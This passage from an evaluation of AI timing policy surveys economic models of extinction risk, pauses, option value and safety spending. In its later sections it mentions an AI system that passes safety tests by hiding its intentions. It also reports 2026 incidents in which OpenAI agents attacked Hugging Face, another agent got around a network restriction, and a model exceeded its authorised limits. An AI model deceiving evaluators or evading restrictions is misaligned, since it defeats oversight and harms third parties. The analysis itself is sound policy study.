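At γ = 2, Jones's welfare function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's average is 1, so welfare today is 6. Doubling consumption raises welfare to 6.5, and a tenfold rise takes it to 6.9. No amount of consumption can take it above 7, a property economists call bounded utility. Even infinite wealth would raise welfare by only a sixth, so it can't justify more than a one-in-seven chance of losing everything.

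With log utility there is no such ceiling, and people would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses a γ above 1, with some estimates around 1.5. At 1.5, his rule gives about eight years of AI and a total risk of 8 percent.

The ceiling is open to question because Jones infers it from how people value today's goods. AI could bring new kinds of goods, like antibiotics, which nobody in 1900 could have bought at any price. The best possible life might then improve, and people might reasonably accept more risk. We can't estimate how much more from the wages of people in dangerous jobs.

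Rich and poor people should also disagree about the gamble. At γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, and would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent. Someone with twice the average consumption values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, and would refuse any yearly risk above 0.8 percent. A decision that suits people in wealthy countries may therefore rule out a gamble that people in poor countries would accept.

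### Longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model is more realistic. Incomes grow by 2 percent a year without AI, people die at a rate of 1 percent a year, and AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts it. The table gives the highest risk at which adopting AI is better than never adopting it.

| | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
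|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite income barely changes the acceptable risk, but halving the death rate raises it about sixfold. In Jones's formula, halving the death rate would justify a 26 percent risk even without faster growth. Extra years of life don't lose value as they add up the way extra dollars do, so longer lives can offset a risk of death directly.

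People who care more about the distant future accept less risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if it also halves the death rate. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the acceptable risk for infinite income at γ = 2 drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because the longer lives of all later generations then count almost in full.

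I wouldn't rely on the 91 percent. Like Bostrom's 97 percent, it comes from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, but someone who cares about the distant future would lose little by waiting for a safer system. The result also depends on how one values a larger population. With a constant birth rate, fewer deaths mean more people, and Jones counts each of them in full.

The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) compares several ways of valuing a larger population. With population growth of 1 percent without AI and 2 percent with it, the acceptable risk was 52 percent if welfare rose in proportion to population, 36 percent if each doubling of the population added the same amount of welfare, and 8 percent if the value of each additional person declined faster than that. Choosing among these is a moral judgment that economic data can't settle.

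### Adding a pause

To evaluate a policy that changes when AI is adopted, we can add a third option to the choice between now and never in Jones's second model, which is adopting AI later, when it may be safer. Suppose adoption today carries a 5 percent risk of extinction, and a one-year pause means a year of 2 percent growth before 10 percent growth begins. The table shows how far the risk must fall during that year for the pause to break even.

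| | AI brings faster growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.64 points | 1.05 points |
| γ = 2 | 0.10 points | 0.56 points |
| γ = 3 | 0.01 points | 0.49 points |

If γ = 2 and AI brings only wealth, the pause is worthwhile if safety work removes at least a fiftieth of the risk, which is the rate McAleese guesses. If AI also halves the death rate, safety work has to remove about a ninth. Similarly, a policy that brings adoption forward a year is worthwhile only if it increases the risk by no more than roughly these fractions.

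The difference is larger for long pauses. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best pause at γ = 2 is about 14 years when AI brings only wealth, but zero when it also halves the death rate. For a risk-averse society, the case for hurrying therefore depends mainly on medicine. An evaluator with time to improve only one estimate of the benefits should work on how many deaths AI would prevent rather than how much it would add to GDP.

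The model still leaves a lot out. In it, nobody learns about the true risk during the pause, and growth doesn't make the world safer, though some economists think it would.

### A much stricter result

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a far more cautious conclusion. They compare 1.75 percent growth under human control with much faster growth after AI has taken over the main decisions. In their preferred case, growth rises to 30 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent and γ is 1.5. A planner acting for all of humanity should then accept a risk of immediate extinction only below 0.28 percent. (One passage gives 0.0028 percent, but their table and discussion both have 0.28.) If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner should accept it only if it was at least 196 years away.

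The acceptable immediate risk is 45 percent with log utility, but only about a thousandth of 1 percent at γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion, humanity should probably avoid transformative AI unless it is almost completely safe.

Most of this caution comes from how they value life, though, not from risk aversion alone. In their formula, welfare is zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would put subsistence at about a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, about 70 times as much as Americans' choices suggest. Using Jones's ratio of 6 instead, with everything else the same, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

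Growiec and Prettner vary the growth rate, the discount rate and γ, but none of those tests would reveal this. Their result is a good reason for caution if you believe a year of life is worth centuries of income. Otherwise, it gives little support to the claim that AI must be almost completely safe.

Their results for log utility are easier to accept, since a year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption. They find that people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less absurd than it sounds, because with 30 percent growth people would soon be far richer than today even after that loss. In the same model, a delay of about eight years would be an equally large loss. So someone who accepts log utility and expects explosive growth should still be willing to wait up to about eight years to remove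 the whole risk.

They also point out that a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks. The γ that matters in practice may therefore be much lower than the average person's.

### What a lost dollar is worth to richer people

Risk aversion also changes the cost of delay. In the earlier example, AI permanently raised American growth from 2 to 5.8 percent, and a year's delay cost $87 trillion over 30 years. But people in year 30 would be 5.4 times as rich as we are. An extra dollar would be worth as much to them as about 18 cents is to us at γ = 1, and about 3 cents at γ = 2.

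| Cost of a one-year delay, in trillions | Plain dollars | Weighted at γ = 1 | Weighted at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Year 30 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Total over 30 years | 87 | 33 | 16 |
| Total over an unlimited future | infinite | infinite | 19 |

At γ = 2 the total stays finite even without a discount rate, because later losses fall on richer people, who need the money less. An evaluator who weights income this way should leave the growth term out of her discount rate, because that term makes the same correction.

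### What a cut in risk has to deliver

The value of a statistical life also gives a simple test for any policy that costs money now. American output is about $86,000 a head, so a policy that costs 1 percent of it for one year costs each resident about $860. At $10 million per life, it pays for itself if it lowers each resident's risk of death by

**860 / 10,000,000 = 0.0086 percentage points**

The break-even risk is about 1 in 11,600, roughly two thirds of an American's annual risk of dying on the road. It is 0.012 percentage points using the Department of Transportation's lowest value of life and 0.005 percentage points using its highest.

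However, this counts only the near-term cost. The next table adds the income that a one-year delay would postpone, using the growth example and converting its totals to dollars per person.

| What the policy costs | Dollars per resident | Break-even cut in each resident's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of income for one year | 860 | 0.0086 points |
| One-year delay, weighted at γ = 2 | 45,000 | 0.45 points |
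| One-year delay, weighted at γ = 1 | 94,000 | 0.94 points |
| One-year delay, plain dollars | 250,000 | 2.5 points |

The postponed income raises the break-even at least fiftyfold. This matters for a policy like a halt on data centres, whose critics tend to talk about the first row. A safety programme that doesn't delay AI has to meet only the break-even in the first row, so it is much easier to justify than a pause that cuts risk by the same amount. The delay figures depend on growth staying at 5.8 percent, and they would be far smaller if the boost ended after ten years. They also leave out the deaths that earlier medicine would have prevented.

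### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much income it should give up to make AI safer. He begins with Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 percent of those it threatened. In 2020 Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid the disease, and lost about 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large.

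Jones is cautious about the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. Covid also killed mainly old people, whereas extinction would kill children too, so the average death would take away more years of life. On the other hand, people could see that staying at home reduced their risk of infection, while nobody has comparable evidence about spending on AI safety.

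The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income. Spread over 20 years, that is 5 to 6 percent of income a year.

But that is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and money may remove only part of it. Jones therefore writes the risk of extinction after spending *x* as

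**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)**

Here *δ₀* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the largest share of it that spending could remove, and *α* is how quickly spending removes that share. In his main case, *δ₀* is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Society spends for ten years and then faces whatever risk remains. People care only about their own lives, and *γ* is 2.

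Jones finds that they should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. If they also give some weight to a future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 percent. He then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third.

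These results are too high for the value of life that Jones uses. At that value, removing the entire 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person, or about 12 percent of income a year for ten years. But in his main case, people pay 15.8 percent a year to remove only a third of the risk. The mistake in the March 2025 draft is that Jones counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but subtracts only one year of lost consumption.

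If we subtract all ten years, the best spending in the main case is zero, because giving up a full year's income would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 per person. Most of the random runs would also end at zero. The best spending would be 15.8 percent if the risk were 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

The argument for large spending still holds at the risk levels many AI researchers report. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a 5 percent risk, the corrected model gives spending of 8.3 percent of GDP a year. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, if money reduces risk as effectively as Jones assumes. If it is only a fifth as effective, or if most of the risk can't be removed at any price, the threshold is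 much higher.

### What ordinary government analysis already supports

Shulman and Thornley evaluate a specific package of spending instead of asking what amount would be ideal. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and includes vaccines, better protective equipment, early detection of new diseases, steps to prevent nuclear war and research on AI safety. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they judge that the package would lower the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

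Their calculation for the United States has four steps:

1. Fewer than 9 billion people are alive, so a global catastrophe would kill an American with a probability of at least 5/9. The package therefore lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
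4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent reduces it to $646 billion.

The package's benefit exceeds its cost even on these unfavourable assumptions. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley prefer to assume a 0.5-point fall in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, which brings the benefit to $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

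The weakest step is the assumption that the package lowers risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds that all fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. They assume a fall in risk per dollar about 12 times as large as Jones does in his main case, which explains why their package passes and his corrected main case doesn't.

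The package is also mostly about disease. AI safety and governance account for an estimated $10 billion at most, so a favourable result for the whole package is weak evidence about the AI part. It is even weaker evidence about slowing AI down, because none of the measures postpones the benefits of AI. An evaluator can apply the same four steps to a pause, but must then subtract the loss from delayed income and medicine.

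Shulman and Thornley's larger aim is to show that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending to prevent catastrophes. They think voters would reject the sacrifices demanded by a policy that put future generations first, while ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much and keep public support. Cost-benefit analysis also gives countries a reason to cooperate. A $1 trillion programme that cut risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their cautious test for the United States alone, but it could pass if several countries split the cost.

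### Whether small risks can price extinction

The value of a statistical life is estimated from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and extinction risk differs from these in both size and kind. The table uses Jones's welfare function at γ = 2 to show how much the size matters. It gives the permanent change in consumption that would balance a risk of immediate death.

| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most a person would give up to avoid it | Least a person would accept to bear it |
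|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 15% | 90% | 47% | no amount is enough |

Simple multiplication works well for risks up to about 1 percent, and most policies that shift the date by a year or so probably change the risk by less than that. For larger risks, it overstates what people would give up to avoid the risk, since they can't pay more than they have, and greatly understates what they would demand to accept it. No income would persuade them to accept a risk above one in seven. When the risk is large, it therefore matters a great deal whether people have a right to safety that others must buy from them or must themselves pay to be safe.

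Extinction differs in kind from individual deaths, and that difference is harder to quantify. Jones's models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person's risk is the same. He notes that many people would object, and that taking their view seriously could justify more caution. A worker who takes a dangerous job expects his children and his country to outlive him. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that having children can partly make up for individual deaths, but nothing can make up for extinction. Humanity may therefore have good reason to accept less risk than individuals accept for themselves.

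The worker also consented to his risk and gets a higher wage for it, whereas most people wouldn't have agreed to the risk or been paid for it if a company launched a dangerous system. Dread may matter too. Shulman and Thornley note that British and American officials have recommended a higher value of life for cancer than for accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die, and suggest the same for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics.

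However, people probably pay for their own safety partly to spare their families grief and poverty, and if everyone died at once, no families would be left behind. I think this is minor compared with the loss of every later generation, but an evaluator who counts only people alive today can't use that loss to outweigh it.

She can account for all of this by multiplying the value of avoiding extinction by a factor and reporting that factor. If extinction is twice as bad per person as an ordinary death, the break-even for 1 percent of income falls from 0.0086 to 0.0043 points, and the break-even for a year's delay at γ = 2 falls from 0.45 to about 0.23 points.

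## Deciding now or waiting for evidence

Each calculation so far has been based on choosing the launch date or the policy with today's evidence. A government could instead delay a launch for a year, see what researchers learn, and decide then. It can end a delay at any time, but it may be unable to undo a launch. Option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more, counts in favour of waiting.

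### What waiting is worth

The launch in the first section has a 90 percent chance of going well, worth 100 units, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, worth minus 500. Launching now has an expected value of 40, and never launching is worth zero. Suppose waiting a year lowers the value of a good launch to 95, because people get the benefits later.

If nobody learns anything during the year, waiting is worth 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 500 = 35.5, which is 4.5 units less than launching now. Suppose instead that researchers finish a perfect test during the year. The company then launches the system if it is safe, for a gain of 95, and never launches it if it is dangerous. Waiting is now worth 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, which is 50 units more than waiting without the test and more than twice the value of launching now.

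Real tests are sometimes wrong. In the middle rows of the table, one in ten safe systems also fails the test, and the company never launches a system that failed.

| Test during the year | Value the test adds | Gain from waiting instead of launching now |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous system, no false alarms | 50 | +45.5 |
| Catches 70% | 26.5 | +22 |
| Catches 30% | 6.5 | +2 |
| Catches 20% | 1.5 | −3 |
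| No test | 0 | −4.5 |

If the test catches fewer than about 17 percent of dangerous systems, the company is better off launching even if the system fails. The test is then worth nothing because no result would change the decision, even though the result still contains some information. The test is also worth nothing if the people in charge would ignore the result, or if a rival launches an equally dangerous system in the meantime.

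Waiting can also lose its value if a launch is reversible. Suppose the company could switch off a dangerous system after a year, losing 20 units instead of 500. Launching now would then be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88, which is more than the value of waiting, even for the perfect test.

Economists first worked out the value of waiting for evidence by studying land use. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) examined the development of wilderness, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". It arises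 only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the matching rule for business investment, which is to go ahead only when deferring would lose more than the information is worth. In our example deferring loses 4.5 units, so the first three tests justify waiting and the fourth doesn't. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for waiting holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one year to another.

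Delay is partly irreversible too, because people die during it, and those deaths count against deferring. A policy that speeds AI up may remove the time in which a useful test would have become available. If it does, the lost option value counts against the policy.

### If evidence comes with time

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. The best-known economic case for adopting AI slowly rests on the same assumption.

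In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability at that point, and some can't switch back to the old one. Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely.

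If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

**N − O > μ × λ × η × [O / (ρ − g₀) + (d − 1) × N / (ρ − g₁)]**

- *N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, which grow at the rates *g₁* and *g₀*.
- *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, and *λ* is the yearly chance that the disaster then strikes.
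- *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- *d* is the yearly damage as a multiple of the sector's output, and *ρ* is the discount rate.

The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance of getting stuck with a disastrous technology this year, multiplied by everything the sector would lose from then on. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and N grows relative to O, so sectors with little potential for damage adopt first and more dangerous ones adopt later. Adoption usually starts slowly and then accelerates.

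In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The damage is one to five times a sector's output, half the sectors can't switch back, and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. After 20 quiet years the probability is down to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. Their formula gives these dates:

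| Growth with the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted | All have adopted, if firms decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 | year 31 |
| 3.8% a year | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 | year 40 |

Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should take longer to spread through the whole economy. A disaster would do more damage because the technology would be more capable, and a few years' delay would matter less because more of the total value would lie in the distant future. This holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement should speed up adoption, though adoption should still be gradual.

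I wouldn't take the dates literally. The model assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses nothing at first. If the new technology started 20 percent better and grew by 2.6 percent, the first sector would adopt it in year 3 and the last in year 35. The model also works only if growth is below the discount rate, which is 4 percent here, so it can't handle the 5.8 percent growth used earlier in this evaluation. The damage it describes is lost output from things like disinformation and cyberattacks, not extinction.

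The last column of the table shows what happens if firms decide for themselves. A firm compares the gain only with the damage it would suffer itself. A social media company, for instance, may profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy. In the example, a firm in the most dangerous sector counts less than half of the damage it would do, so firms finish adopting 12 to 19 years too early.

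A government can correct this with a tax on use that equals the expected damage each firm ignores. The tax should be higher in sectors where switching back would be hard. It can eventually fall to zero, but only if society learns about the danger faster than the technology grows. The government also has to set a separate rate for each sector. A uniform tax delays everyone without changing who goes first, so it fails if the firms that do the most harm to others have the least to lose themselves.

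For that case, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with little potential for damage may use the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. A well-chosen sandbox always improves on no regulation, and combining it with a uniform tax is better still. Both policies require some knowledge of which uses are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that a single government controls adoption, but Quartz reports that the economist Tyler Cowen has raised the possibility that a rival nation develops less safe AI anyway.

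### If evidence comes only from use

Gans (2024) makes the opposite case in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes that harms appear only when people use AI, and sooner when use is wider, so slowing adoption also slows learning about them. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that society can discover harms without using the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning".

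His model has two periods. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 unit in each period, but does 4 units of damage if AI is harmful, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 27 percent, using AI for one period is worth 1 − 0.27 × 4 = −0.08, so a government that could learn nothing would ban it. But if the government allows full use, it will know by the second period whether AI is harmful, and can stop if so. The 73 percent chance that it can continue adds 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66, so allowing full use is worth about 0.58 in total.

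If adoption is reversible, full use is best as long as the chance of harm is below

**(1 + D) × b / (d + D × b)**

where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and *D* the weight on the second period. (Gans's first proposition has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own derivation gives a plus.) Here the limit is 39 percent, compared with 25 percent if nobody learns anything. If adoption is irreversible, a partial rollout can be best, because it reveals something about the danger and leaves part of the economy free.

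| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period use without learning | With learning, reversible | With learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | all | all | 69% |
| 27% | none | all | 45% |
| 35% | none | all | none |
| 45% | none | none | none |

Learning makes an optimistic government more careful if it can't reverse adoption, and makes a mildly pessimistic one bolder.

This argument works only if society survives the first harm. A school that finds AI is making its students lazy can change its rules next term, but nobody learns from a catastrophe that kills everyone, and one that kills a tenth of humanity does far too much harm to serve as a test. Gans mostly has job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity in mind. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans also finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance, but liability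 can't address extinction because no court would be left to award damages.

He is right, though, that laboratory tests miss a lot. They can show whether a model gives dangerous advice, but not how millions of people will change their behaviour over ten years. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit them. Gans would also fund AI designs that the market neglects, because a government that discovers a harm needs something safer to switch to. Nuclear power, for example, got locked into reactor designs that served military needs better than safety.

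An evaluator should therefore identify where evidence about each danger would come from. A pause in training that leaves current models in use still allows most of the learning that comes from using them, while a ban on AI in schools prevents most of what people could learn from its use there. But some dangers may appear only in stronger models, which a pause would prevent anyone from studying.

### A rule instead of a date

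One version of Bostrom's timing model covers a company that has a finished system but doesn't know how dangerous it is. The initial chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time this work removes another fifth of the remaining risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

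After each test, the company revises its estimate with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the risk levels that made the result likely. The results for the first two tests are:

| | Average risk without tests | If every test so far was a pass | If every test so far was a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| After the second test | 32% | 13% | 56% |

After two tests, the estimated risk of the same system on the same day could be 13 or 56 percent, depending on the results. No fixed launch date suits both cases, so Bostrom uses a computer to work backwards from the end of the process and find whether to launch or wait at each moment, given each set of beliefs. Under the best rule, the company usually waits briefly for the early safety gains and test results, then launches within a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous. The launch comes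 sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures.

The tests improve the expected result only slightly, partly because they are infrequent and crude. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. Tests like these mostly identify very risky systems.

In Bostrom's tests, more dangerous systems fail more often, which may not be true of real tests. A system that recognises a test and hides its intentions might pass because it is dangerous. An evaluator who considers this likely should give a pass much less weight than it has in the table, but a failure would still be informative.

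### What a conditional policy needs

A law or company policy based on such a rule has to specify in advance what result stops the work, who measures it, what allows the work to restart, and who has to obey. Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how these decisions can turn out.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until late August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. About three weeks after that run restarted, an agent in another training run got around a network restriction. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause, the Press Trust of India reported. The company also shelved the public release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

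| Part of the policy | What OpenAI did | What a stronger version would have |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Stopped after incidents, and withheld a release after poor test results | Limits published before training begins |
| Measurement | Relied mainly on its own tests and monitoring | Outside evaluators with full access |
| Restart | Resumed when it was confident in its safeguards | A test that the new safeguards must pass |
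| Obedience | Chose to stop | A regulator or court that can order a stop |

These cases show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice and restart it later, and that a bad test result can hold back a product. A pause can therefore be partial or temporary. The cases don't show that the pauses made AI safer, since nobody knows what would have happened without them. The later incident might mean that OpenAI restarted too soon, or that it had become better at noticing problems. The cases also don't show how much the pauses changed the date of transformative AI, because other research continued.

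The measurement also came too late to be of much use as a trigger. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

It is hardest to hold a company to a promise to pause when pausing would lose it its lead. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That may be sensible if a careless rival would otherwise take over. But a promise has little option value if the company can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep, so an evaluator should multiply the benefit of a conditional policy by the chance that someone will follow it.

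Governments can prepare without pausing AI development. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, testing before deployment, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect the benefits of AI to outweigh its risks and want to avoid heavy regulation for now. But it takes years to build a competent regulator, so a government that doesn't start until the danger is unmistakable probably won't have one in time.

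The example at the start of this section shows why preparation can be worthwhile. Improving a test so that it catches 70 percent of dangerous systems instead of 20 percent adds 25 units, more than five times the loss from a year's delay. Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would hardly burden companies, which is plausible for reporting but less so for mandatory testing. The measures also only make it possible to act, so they reduce risk only if a later government does so.

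### When a pause doesn't end

Waiting has option value only if the wait ends. Bostrom describes how a pause could continue even though nobody wants it to be permanent. People tend to give far more weight to immediate costs than to the same costs later. Someone who has resolved to swim may stand at the edge of cold water and keep putting it off. Similarly, officials might sincerely plan to allow a launch in two years, but find that the danger feels too close when the time comes.

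The damage depends on how good the tests are. The next table uses the earlier example and assumes the value of a good launch falls by 5 percent with each year of waiting. The middle column gives the highest chance of a permanent ban at which a one-year pause is still better than launching now. The last column gives the longest pause that is still better than launching now, if the pause is certain to end.

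| Test | Highest acceptable chance of a permanent ban | Longest worthwhile pause |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every dangerous system, no false alarms | 53% | nearly 16 years |
| Catches 70% | 35% | 7.5 years |
| Catches 30% | 5% | 1.5 years |

A pause can overrun by years and still be worthwhile if it will produce excellent evidence, but it has to end almost on time if the evidence will be weak. Supporters of a pause should therefore be able to name the research it makes possible and say when the results will arrive.

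A law can make a pause expire automatically unless the legislature votes to extend it. Each extension then needs a majority, and opponents can ask what anyone has learned since the last vote. But the pause may expire while systems are still failing their tests, because the legislature is deadlocked or companies have lobbied against an extension. If the pause instead continues until a company proves its system safe, nobody can launch a dangerous system just because the legislature failed to act, but a standard of proof that no system could meet would make the ban permanent.

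One compromise is to let the general pause expire but keep a narrow ban on launching any system that has failed a specified test. Companies could resume development on a known date, and a failed system would stay off the market until it passed. The regulator would need the power to update the test, since companies will learn to pass an old one. It would also need to publish its reasons for each change, so that it can't quietly make the test impossible to pass.

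## Deciding when long-run effects cannot be foreseen

A test can show within a year whether an AI system misbehaves. No test will show how a one-year delay affects people in 2500, so waiting for evidence doesn't help with effects that distant. An evaluator who wants to count them can run into three different difficulties:

- She knows an effect's direction but not its size. Earlier cures save lives, but postponing them by a year might cost 2 million lives or 46 million.
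- She doesn't know the direction, but she has reasonable probabilities. If a delay is 60 percent likely to put more careful people in charge of AI and 40 percent likely to put less careful people in charge, she can still calculate an expected value.
- She has no basis for any probability. Nobody has data on how the date of a technology like this changes political institutions three centuries later.

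Expected value copes with the first two, at least in principle. In the last case there is no probability to multiply by.

### The cluelessness argument

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a story in which a boy named Johann Kühberger saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman turned the worry raised by such cases into a general argument. He argued that an act's consequences include everything that follows from it, for all time. Nearly all of them are unforeseeable, and together they probably outweigh the ones we can foresee. So if consequences decide which act is right, we never have any idea which act is right.

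In *Cluelessness*, Greaves rejects the reply that an action's effects fade like ripples on a pond. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people, and so change which child some of them conceive that day. That child then does a lifetime of things the other child wouldn't have done.

Another reply, that the unforeseen effects cancel out, is only partly true. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Their total will typically be about 80 in one direction or the other, and this typical size grows with the square root of the number of effects. A foreseeable benefit of 10 would usually be too small to change whether the act does more good than harm.

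Greaves accepts that we can't be much more than 50 percent confident that any act will turn out better than its alternative, but she denies that this matters in what she calls simple cases. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, in exactly the same ways. The two possibilities deserve equal probability, so they cancel out when we compare the expected values of the two acts, leaving only the foreseeable effects.

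This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle because it can give contradictory probabilities. If you know nothing about the next book someone will take from a shelf, the chance that it's red could be one half (red or not red) or one in ten (red or any of nine other colours). Greaves replies that the principle needs limits but nobody can do without it entirely, since even the statistics of medical trials depend on something like it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she thinks.

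In her complex cases, there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects and different, equally specific reasons to expect bad ones, with no agreed way of weighing them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't cancel out, because they are not symmetrical.

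Changing when transformative AI arrives has both kinds of effect. It changes who is born, but a future tyrant is as likely to be born with a delay as without one. The effects in the next table are of the complex kind.

| | Possible long-run gain if AI arrives a year later | Possible long-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Legislatures have time to limit what one company or leader can do with AI | An authoritarian government has time to catch up |
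| Values | People settle more moral questions before they build the answers into AI | A less tolerant generation of leaders makes the choice |
| Institutions | Governments learn to control dangerous technologies | Governments keep the surveillance powers they used to do it |
| Politics | Workers adjust gradually, which keeps elections calmer | Slower growth makes voters more hostile to foreigners and to trade |

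Each row describes something that could last for centuries, especially if advanced AI helps those in power stay there. Greaves says that any large government policy, such as raising taxes or going to war, has this structure.

### Acting without a single probability

Many philosophers think that a person with evidence this poor should keep every probability the evidence allows, rather than pick one, and calculate each option's expected value under all of them. *Should you go with your best guess* defends such indeterminate beliefs as a rational alternative to a best guess.

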